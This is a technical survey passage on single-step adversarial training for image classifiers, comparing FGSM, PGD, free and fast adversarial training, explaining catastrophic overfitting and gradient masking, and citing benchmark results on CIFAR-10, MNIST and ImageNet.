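# Single-step adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting in vision and language models

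## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the cost of the attack

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that a person cannot tell from the original, because someone has shifted the pixel values slightly in a carefully chosen pattern. Adversarial training computes such patterns throughout training and fits the network to the altered images. It has held up where most other defences have failed. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because the attack that finds the pattern has to run on every training image each time the image is used.

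The attack that needs the least computation takes a single step, guided by the gradient of the network's error. The usual alternative takes about ten smaller steps. Researchers have argued since the mid-2010s over whether the single-step attack is good enough to train on. Training on it can produce robust networks with a fraction of the computation, but it can also end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly loses robustness to stronger attacks while remaining robust to the single-step attack.

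### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the colour values in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled the altered image a gibbon.

To make the idea exact, write an image as a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel, and write $y$ for its correct label. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image that the classifier gets right and call $x+\delta$ adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong, if it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and if it is still a valid image. The perturbations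 that satisfy the distance and validity conditions make up the perturbation set, and $\epsilon$ is its radius. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, write the set as

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)=\{\delta \;:\; \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]\},$$

where $p$ fixes how to measure size. Work on single-step training mostly uses $p=\infty$. The l-infinity norm of $\delta$ is its largest absolute entry, so every colour value may move up or down by as much as $\epsilon$, independently of the rest. (The shape is a cube, though everyone calls it a ball.)

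The usual radius is 8/255. Image files store each colour value in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may shift it by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. Researchers use this limit partly for convenience. A person would still recognise a photograph rotated by ten degrees, but the rotated image lies far outside the set of allowed changes, and robustness within that set does not imply robustness to the rotation.

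### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked instead for weights that make the worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

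The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization is the training. If the highest loss for an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation can change the model's prediction for it, whatever method an attacker uses to search.

Unfortunately, that guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network because the loss depends on thousands of variables and has many local maxima. Every practical version of adversarial training therefore uses a perturbation with high loss instead of the one with the highest loss, and the debate over single-step training is about how rough an approximation is acceptable.

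For each batch of images, an attack first produces $\delta$. The trainer then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights on $x+\delta$ as though it were ordinary data. This update ignores how $\delta$ itself depends on the weights. To justify this, Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth and $\delta$ is an exact maximiser, the gradient at $x+\delta$ gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. Neither condition strictly holds in practice, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and real attacks find only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. However, they used a multi-step attack, and a one-step attack strays further from the theorem's conditions.

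### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues obtained their attack by pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the perturbation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as colour value $i$ increases. Close to $x$,

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+g_1\delta_1+g_2\delta_2+\dots+g_n\delta_n .$$

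Suppose this held exactly across the whole l-infinity ball. Each term contains only its own $\delta_i$, which may range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so one can maximise the terms separately. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\epsilon$. The maximum therefore sits at a corner of the ball,

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

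and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $g$. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. (Clipping $x+\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1 takes care of pixels that are already near black or white.)

For an input of three numbers with gradient $g=(0.5,\,-2,\,0.1)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, FGSM gives $\delta=(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1)$, and the linear estimate of the rise in the loss is $0.05+0.2+0.01=0.26$. Scaling the gradient itself so that its largest entry has size 0.1 gives $(0.025,\,-0.1,\,0.005)$ and a rise of only 0.213. The sign matters more than the size because the l-infinity ball limits each coordinate separately, so moving a weak coordinate all the way doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

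With $n$ inputs and an average slope of size $m$, the estimated rise is $\epsilon mn$. It grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how this difference affects training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.25. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on images with random shifts of plus or minus $\epsilon$ per pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%.

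For logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, the linear argument is exact and FGSM finds the worst input in the ball. For deep networks it is an approximation, and perhaps a worse one than it first appears. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces that a network's output passes through along a line, and found significantly more of them in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The count is a crude measure of bending, since the slope may hardly change between neighbouring pieces, but it is evidence against the linear assumption in the direction where FGSM relies on it.

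### Several steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one long step with several short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start from $\delta=0$, or more often from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x+\delta$.
3. Move every entry of $\delta$ by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
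4. Project back into the set, which for the l-infinity ball means cutting any entry beyond $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ back to that limit and keeping the pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Return to the second step until the allotted number of steps has run out.

The update is $\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)\big)$, and PGD-10 applies it ten times. The word "descent" in the name comes from minimisation, although the attack increases the loss. For training on small colour images, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two colour levels each within a radius of eight levels, which is enough to reach the edge of the ball with steps left to change direction.

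If the loss were linear, PGD would end at the same corner as FGSM and the extra steps would not help. When the loss curves, FGSM can overshoot, as a one-variable example shows. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by $2\delta-20\delta^2$, and let $\epsilon=0.1$. The slope at zero is 2, so FGSM jumps to $\delta=0.1$, which is past the peak, and the loss rises by $0.2-0.2=0$. PGD with steps of 0.025 goes first to 0.025, where the loss is up by 0.0375 and the slope is still positive, and then to 0.05, where the loss is up by 0.05 and the slope is zero. It stops there, at the worst point in the ball. With thousands of variables, changing one colour value can also flip the sign of another's slope, and FGSM misses this because it computes the gradient only once.

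This matters less when the radius $\epsilon$ is small. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find inputs near those that PGD finds.

PGD is not guaranteed to reach the true maximum either. The best evidence for it is an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

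### What the attack costs

A forward pass runs an input through the network to compute its output and loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers to compute gradients. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update that follows.

| Training method | Attack, forward + backward | Weight update, forward + backward | Total per update |
|---|---|---|---|
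| Ordinary | none | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| FGSM | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 + 7 | 1 + 1 | 8 + 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 + 10 | 1 + 1 | 11 + 11 |

FGSM training thus takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the same estimate. PGD-10 training takes five and a half times as much compute as FGSM training. A random starting point adds no passes. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports 20 million backward passes for a one-step run and 80 million for PGD-7, which matches the two-to-eight ratio in the table.

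Single-step training is also faster in measured time. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with multi-step PGD. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the times were a little over two hours and just under eight. Saving six hours would not justify losing robustness, but the same factor applies to networks that take weeks to train. Training time was already a problem in early work on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which proposed reusing one backward pass for both attack and update, put PGD-7 training of a wide network at about four days on a single graphics card.

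### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a specific attack at a specific radius, and the figure means little unless both are stated.

Three datasets recur. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in a hundred classes. Tiny-ImageNet consists of photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes from the much larger ImageNet collection. Pan and Yao's results for plain multi-step PGD training at radius 8/255 give a sense of what is normal, in per cent:

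| Dataset | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35 | 48.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 | 26.68 | 25.82 | 21.44 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37 | 23.36 | 22.78 | 17.04 |

The figures fall from left to right as the attack gets stronger. A network's true robust accuracy is the fraction of images it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. An attack tries only some of those perturbations. Any misclassification it finds is a counterexample that anyone can check, but a better search might succeed where it fails. A weak attack can therefore overstate robustness but never understate it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) place the burden of proof on the defender, who must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

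Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to standardise robustness testing. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, and they maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 guesses by random search. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without randomised components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its figures are also upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

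Their most extreme case was a CIFAR-10 model with 89.48% robust accuracy under one of the two PGD variants and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Gaps like this usually come from gradient masking, in which harmful inputs still exist inside the perturbation set but the gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this. The predictions stay the same, but the probability of the chosen label gets so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD without a gradient to follow. When Croce and Hein scaled the scores of a published model with this problem back down, the same attack began to work.

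Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on them. Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masked gradients: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and success rates that stop rising as the radius grows or stay below 100% when the radius is unlimited.

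These symptoms do not cover every case. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested an FGSM-trained network every few dozen batches as its robustness collapsed. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack climbed to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network on most images. Checking for one-step attacks that beat iterative ones would have missed this collapse, because the longer attack was the stronger one.

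## The case that one gradient step is enough

In 2018 few researchers would have trained a network on FGSM alone. Networks trained that way resisted FGSM but failed under PGD, so most people concluded that robustness required training on a multi-step attack. Few laboratories could afford to do that on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One team that trained on 30-step attacks used 128 graphics cards.

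Two papers, from 2019 and 2020, disputed that conclusion and introduced the claim that one step is enough. The first paper's method, free adversarial training, uses the same backward pass to compute the attack and the weight update. The second paper's method, fast adversarial training, is ordinary FGSM training with a random starting point.

### Free adversarial training

PGD training computes the gradients for the weights and for the input in separate backward passes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* introduced a method that computes both in a single pass.

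The algorithm starts with $\delta=0$ and a chosen number of replays $m$. For each minibatch (the group of images, often 128, on which the network trains at one time) it repeats the following steps $m$ times:

1. Run $x+\delta$ forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass and keep two gradients, $g_\theta$ for the weights and $g_x$ for the input.
3. Update the weights: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau g_\theta$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.
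4. Update the perturbation: $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_x)$.
5. Clip every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

It then loads the next minibatch and keeps $\delta$ as it is.

The replays are necessary because one backward pass allows only one attack step. With $m=8$, each image gets eight attack steps in a row, and the weights change after every one. To keep the total computation fixed, the group divided the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by $m$, so 200 epochs become 25. Eight replays produce eight weight updates from eight forward and eight backward passes, the same number of passes that PGD-7 needs for one update.

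The savings require some compromises. Step 2 computes the gradient with the old weights, but the resulting perturbation is used with the new ones. The first replay of each minibatch uses a perturbation computed for different images. And because step 4 moves each entry of the perturbation by the whole radius, an entry that starts at zero moves to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. If its gradient later changes sign, it returns to zero and then, one replay later, reaches the opposite edge. Each entry is therefore always $-\epsilon$, $0$ or $\epsilon$, except where pixels are clipped at black or white.

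Showing a network the same images many times in a row might also make it forget the others. But even at $m=16$, non-robust networks trained with replays were more accurate on clean images than networks trained with PGD-7, so the drop in accuracy from replaying looked tolerable.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with a wide residual network, the group obtained these results (accuracies in per cent):

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
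|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.83 | 41.15 | 800 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

With eight replays, free training was slightly more robust than PGD-7 and took about a seventh of the time. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-100, where its robustness was 25.88% and PGD-7's was 22.76%. But with only two replays, its robustness on CIFAR-10 was just 33.92%. Free training takes one gradient step per weight update, but it works well only when several steps build up on the same images, so it is weak evidence that an isolated step is enough.

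Free training's small lead on CIFAR-10 also disappears under a stronger attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published models, free training had 41.47% robust accuracy and the PGD-7 model of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%. Free training was still far more robust than its low compute would suggest.

### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues asked why free training was robust when FGSM training was not, even though both take steps of the full radius. One difference was that FGSM starts from the unaltered image, while free training starts from the perturbation left by the previous step. They saw little reason for a perturbation made for other images to be an especially good starting point, and guessed that any non-zero start would help.

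Their method, which later papers call FGSM-RS for "random start", handles each minibatch as follows:

1. Draw every entry of a starting perturbation $\eta$ at random, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\eta$.
3. Add $\alpha$ times the sign of that gradient, with $\alpha=1.25\,\epsilon$.
4. Clip every entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, which gives the perturbation $\delta$.
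5. Update the weights on $x+\delta$, using a second forward and backward pass.

At $\epsilon=8/255$ the step is ten colour levels long. If a colour value has a positive gradient and starts at $-2$ levels or higher, the step carries it to the edge at 8. If it starts lower, it ends between 2 and 8. About five entries in eight therefore finish at the edge and the rest finish inside, all of them in the direction of the gradient's sign. With a step of 16 levels, every entry reaches the edge wherever it began, and the random start affects only where the gradient is computed.

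Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, moving every pixel up or down at random by half the radius $\epsilon$ and then taking a gradient step of the same size. Each pixel's total change was therefore $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$. Wong and colleagues compared that version with their own on MNIST at radius 0.3, training each one ten times from different random seeds. The older version averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed badly. Switching to a full-length step alone did not help, but drawing the start uniformly from the whole range raised the average to 72.92%, and making both changes raised it to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

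### The CIFAR-10 results

For the main experiment, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, at radius 8/255. They attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. They also used two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in training networks quickly. A cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero, cuts training from hundreds of epochs to tens, and much of the arithmetic is done with 16-bit numbers. This combination is labelled the fast recipe in the table below, which gives accuracies in per cent.

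| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.37 |
| The same with early stopping | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.89 |
| FGSM, start from previous minibatch's perturbation | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.06 |
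| The same with early stopping | 70.93 | 40.38 | 8.81 |
| Free, $m=8$, as published | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, $m=8$, fast recipe | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.91 |
| PGD-7, as published | 87.30 | 45.80 | 4,965.71 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Changing only the attack's starting point raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 44.01%. Neither run used the extra attack steps that were widely thought essential. This is the strongest single comparison in the case for single-step training, because both runs used the same network, training recipe and amount of computation.

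The two zeros are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In these runs the network gained some robustness at first, then lost all of it within a couple of epochs. Ordinary overfitting is a gap in performance between training images and new ones, but these networks failed against PGD even on their training images. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs didn't reveal the collapse, since they scored 85.18% and 86.05%, both higher than the best one-step network.

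Because the collapse is so abrupt, a simple check can catch it. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked one training minibatch with five-step PGD, and if accuracy had suddenly dropped, they stopped training and restored the network from before the drop. This early stopping recovered robust accuracy of 38.86% for the zero start and 40.38% for the long step, but clean accuracy fell to about 71%, so the stopped runs were not as good as runs that never failed. The likely reason is that they ended after roughly two thirds of the schedule, while the learning rate was still high and the network had not converged.

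Wong and colleagues also varied the step size from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy rose steadily up to 10/255 but ended at 0% for steps longer than 11/255. Because the best step size is so close to those that fail, changing the radius, the dataset or the learning rate could easily make training fail. Wong and colleagues warned that the schedule and the number of epochs could also make a collapse more likely. Later work found that the random start fails too once the radius reaches 10/255.

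"Fast is better than free" attributes the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from a zero start moves each colour value by the full radius $\epsilon$, so the network never trains on smaller changes and might learn to resist only the extreme ones. When a collapsed network was attacked with PGD, the harmful perturbations did tend to lie between zero and the edge of the allowed range. The explanation fits less well with the result for FGSM started from the previous minibatch's perturbation. If the first perturbation is zero, as in free training, the later ones also contain only the values $-\epsilon$, 0 and $\epsilon$ (apart from clipped pixels), yet that network kept 42.37% accuracy against PGD.

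### Separating the attack from the recipe

The paper became famous for a different comparison. Fast training reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while PGD training as Mądry and colleagues had published it took about 80 hours. Fast training was nearly 800 times faster, but very little of that speedup comes from using one attack step instead of seven.

Wong and colleagues timed the published PGD code on their own graphics card, so the comparison used the same hardware but a different network and training recipe. When they ran PGD-7 on the small network with the fast recipe, it reached the 45% target in 17.49 minutes. Changing the network and recipe therefore made PGD training about 280 times faster. Replacing PGD with the one-step attack cut the time to 6.34 minutes, a further 2.8-fold speedup. This is less than the fourfold saving per epoch because the one-step method needed 15 epochs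 to reach the target, while PGD-7 needed ten. Free training took 17.44 minutes, about as long as PGD-7, mainly because it still needed 80 epochs.

The published figures also came from weaker tests, with 20 attack steps instead of 50. This makes fast training's result somewhat more impressive, because it matched the old result with a smaller network and under a harder attack.

In the full-length runs under the fast recipe, one-step (fast) training reached 46.06% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, free training 46.18% in 21 minutes, and PGD-7 50.69% in 69 minutes. Fast training was about as robust as free training and classified five percentage points more of the clean images correctly. PGD-7 was 4.6 points more robust than fast training but took over five times as long. Its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower, a small loss for the extra robustness.

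PGD-7 also trained for 40 epochs in that comparison, against 30 for the one-step method, which could have contributed to the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) reran the comparison in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, with 30 epochs for both methods and five random seeds each. Fast training reached 45.10% and PGD-10 reached 50.04%, so the gap of about five points comes from the attack. Two-step PGD reached 48.43%, which means that one additional step closed about two thirds of the gap. Free training, with 96 epochs, reached 45.90%.

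Wong and colleagues wrote that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This is true if "PGD training" means the published PGD-7 model that was then the standard. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results broadly support that reading, with 43.21% robust accuracy for the published FGSM model and 44.04% for the PGD-7 model. But the claim is false when both methods use the same network and training recipe, because the recipe that made FGSM training so quick also improved PGD training, and PGD gained more robustness from it.

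There is a weaker version of the claim that the results do support. For someone with six minutes of computing time, or someone who wants to try many ideas quickly, one step gives a usable robust network sooner than seven. But longer one-step training does not buy the remaining robustness, at least not here: going from 15 epochs to 30 added only about a point. (Pan and Yao find that some newer one-step methods, with better starting points and added regularisation, do match or exceed PGD training.)

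### MNIST and ImageNet

Because PGD can overstate robustness, Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robustness of a small MNIST network. Each ReLU unit outputs either zero or its own input, so a ReLU network is linear once the on-off state of every unit is fixed. A solver can treat these states as yes-or-no variables and check whether any allowed perturbation changes the label, so gradient masking cannot affect the result.

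Two copies of the network were trained at radius 0.3, one with fast training, which takes a single gradient step, and one with 40-step PGD. At radius 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for the fast-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least in a network of this size. Verification was too slow at the full radius of 0.3, so the networks were tested with PGD attacks instead. Accuracy under attack was 88.77% with fast training and 89.90% with PGD training.

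Croce and Hein later measured 82.93% robust accuracy for the fast model at radius 0.3, nearly six points below the published figure. The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point and kept 88.50%. The gradient-free Square Attack did the most damage to the fast model. Testing with PGD had evidently overstated that model's robustness, although its accuracy came nowhere near collapsing.

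On ImageNet, the appeal of cheap training is easiest to see. The Maryland group trained a ResNet-50 with free training in under 50 hours on four graphics cards. It kept about 43% robust accuracy at radius 2/255. Wong and colleagues matched this in 12 hours, also on four cards, by adding a third DAWNBench trick, which is to train on smaller images first and full-sized ones last. Their results were as follows, in per cent:

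| Radius | Training | Clean | PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Fast | 60.90 | 43.43 | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free, $m=4$ | 64.37 | 43.28 | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | Fast | 55.45 | 30.18 | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free, $m=4$ | 60.42 | 31.08 | 52.20 |

Free training had better clean accuracy at both radii. Its training time falls to 38.76 hours with 16-bit arithmetic, so a fairer estimate of the speed-up is about three times rather than four. When Wong and colleagues applied the whole fast recipe to free training at radius 4/255, with the same amount of computation, its robust accuracy fell to about 27 or 28%, though they had not tuned the recipe for free training.

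These experiments compare low-compute methods with each other. *Adversarial Training for Free!* comes closest to testing one against PGD on ImageNet. A network trained with two-step PGD at radius 4/255 had 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 31.8% for free training. The two-step network was also four points more accurate on clean images, but it took three and a half times as long to train, and the Maryland group described its advantage as slight. Free training nearly matched it when they used ResNet-152, a much larger network that took about 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one.

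The ImageNet results also use radii of 2/255 and 4/255, smaller than the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and FGSM is more accurate at small radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM, without a random start, kept 42.1% at 2/255 and 30.6% at 4/255, slightly more than their runs with a random start. The ImageNet results are therefore good evidence that one step can be enough at a small radius, but not that the random start is the reason.

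## The case that single-step robustness is false

The evidence against single-step training predates fast adversarial training. By 2017, researchers had trained large ImageNet classifiers on one-step attacks and found that the networks resisted those attacks but remained easy to fool in other ways. Later experiments showed that the random start Wong and colleagues introduced, which had seemed to fix the problem, works only up to a certain perturbation radius and for a limited number of epochs.

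### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial examples and drew the size of each perturbation at random, up to 16 colour levels. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 88.7% of images that FGSM had shifted by eight levels, but only 76.6% of clean images. An attack is supposed to raise the loss, but this one evidently helped the network.

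They attributed this to what they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so a network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not. The effect vanished when they switched to a single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which doesn't require the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, whose changes are more varied.

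*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true label. In that experiment, small steps in the gradient's direction slightly lowered the loss. The network may therefore not need to decode anything from the perturbation, because an attack that moves the image in a harmless direction will fail whether or not it uses the label.

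Removing the leak did not make the network robust. After training on steps towards the least likely class, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack at a radius of 16 levels, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under an iterative version of the attack, accuracy fell to 1.5% for the adversarially trained network and 0.7% for the ordinary one. The large radius only partly explains this, since at two levels the adversarially trained network still classified only 29.1% correctly under the iterative attack, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary one.

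Kurakin and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks, because they expected this to protect a network against attackers who could not see its weights.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested the same network again and found that it was vulnerable to those attackers too. They traced the problem to the training objective. Single-step training minimises

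$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_\theta,\,y)\big],\qquad \delta_\theta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice, because they determine both how the network classifies the attacked image and which perturbation the attack chooses. The loss can therefore be low because no perturbation in the set does any harm, which is what the trainer wants. It can also be low because the loss surface bends so sharply near the image that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point, while harmful perturbations remain elsewhere in the set:

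$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_\theta,\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The exact min-max objective would penalise this second solution heavily, but under the single-step version it looks the same as real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues compare this solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective while defeating the objective's purpose.

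The argument shows that the bad solution exists and suggests why training would stay there, since the weights change little when the loss is near zero. It doesn't explain how training reaches that solution. Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, so no update directly optimizes for a weaker attack.

Measurements on the trained network support the argument. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the problem was that they were misleading, not that they were too small. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against other, undefended networks, which is hard to explain if training had only taught the network to resist strong perturbations.

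Simple changes to the attack exposed the weakness. The table gives error rates in per cent at a radius of 16/256. Both networks misclassify 22.0% of clean images.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
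| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

The trained network made more errors on perturbations computed from a different network than on those computed from its own gradients. Replacing half of the step with random noise raised its error from 26.6% to 64.8%. This caused even more errors than taking two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step from the image than the gradient.

If the weights can weaken the attack, one remedy is to take some perturbations from networks that stay fixed during training. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this, the worst error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The one-step attack also recovered some strength, reaching 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, depending on which fixed networks they used. But iterative attacks using the trained network's own gradients succeeded about as often as before.

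The problem also occurred on datasets other than ImageNet. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports label leaking and gradient masking after one-step training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at radii of 12 or 16 levels.

### The collapse in a training log

Finding when the failure begins requires testing a network during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) tracked a PreAct-ResNet18, a small residual network, through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 without a random start. For the first dozen epochs, the network was robust to both FGSM and PGD-10. Around epoch 13, its PGD-10 accuracy on test images dropped suddenly and soon reached zero, while its FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images.

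Andriushchenko and Flammarion report a similar run that collapsed around epoch 23 of 30. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been almost as strong as the multi-step one. The network therefore had real robustness early on and lost it as training continued.

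Accuracy against the training attack suddenly doubles during this collapse, so a log that records only that attack appears to show a large improvement. The new accuracy of 86.7% is suspiciously high because it exceeds the clean accuracy of about 85% that Wong and colleagues measured for a collapsed network of the same kind. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same pattern on ImageNet.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli shortened the FGSM perturbation without changing its direction to see what had happened to the attack. Before the collapse, longer perturbations caused more errors. Afterwards, perturbations about 20% of the full length caused the most errors, and accuracy recovered as the length increased further. The full step was passing over misclassified images and landing on ones the network classified correctly.

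The gap between the two attacks also appears in larger networks. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a wide residual network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10. After 4,000 iterations, FGSM and PGD raised the network's loss by similar amounts, but by iteration 60,000 PGD raised it far more.

### How far the random start helps

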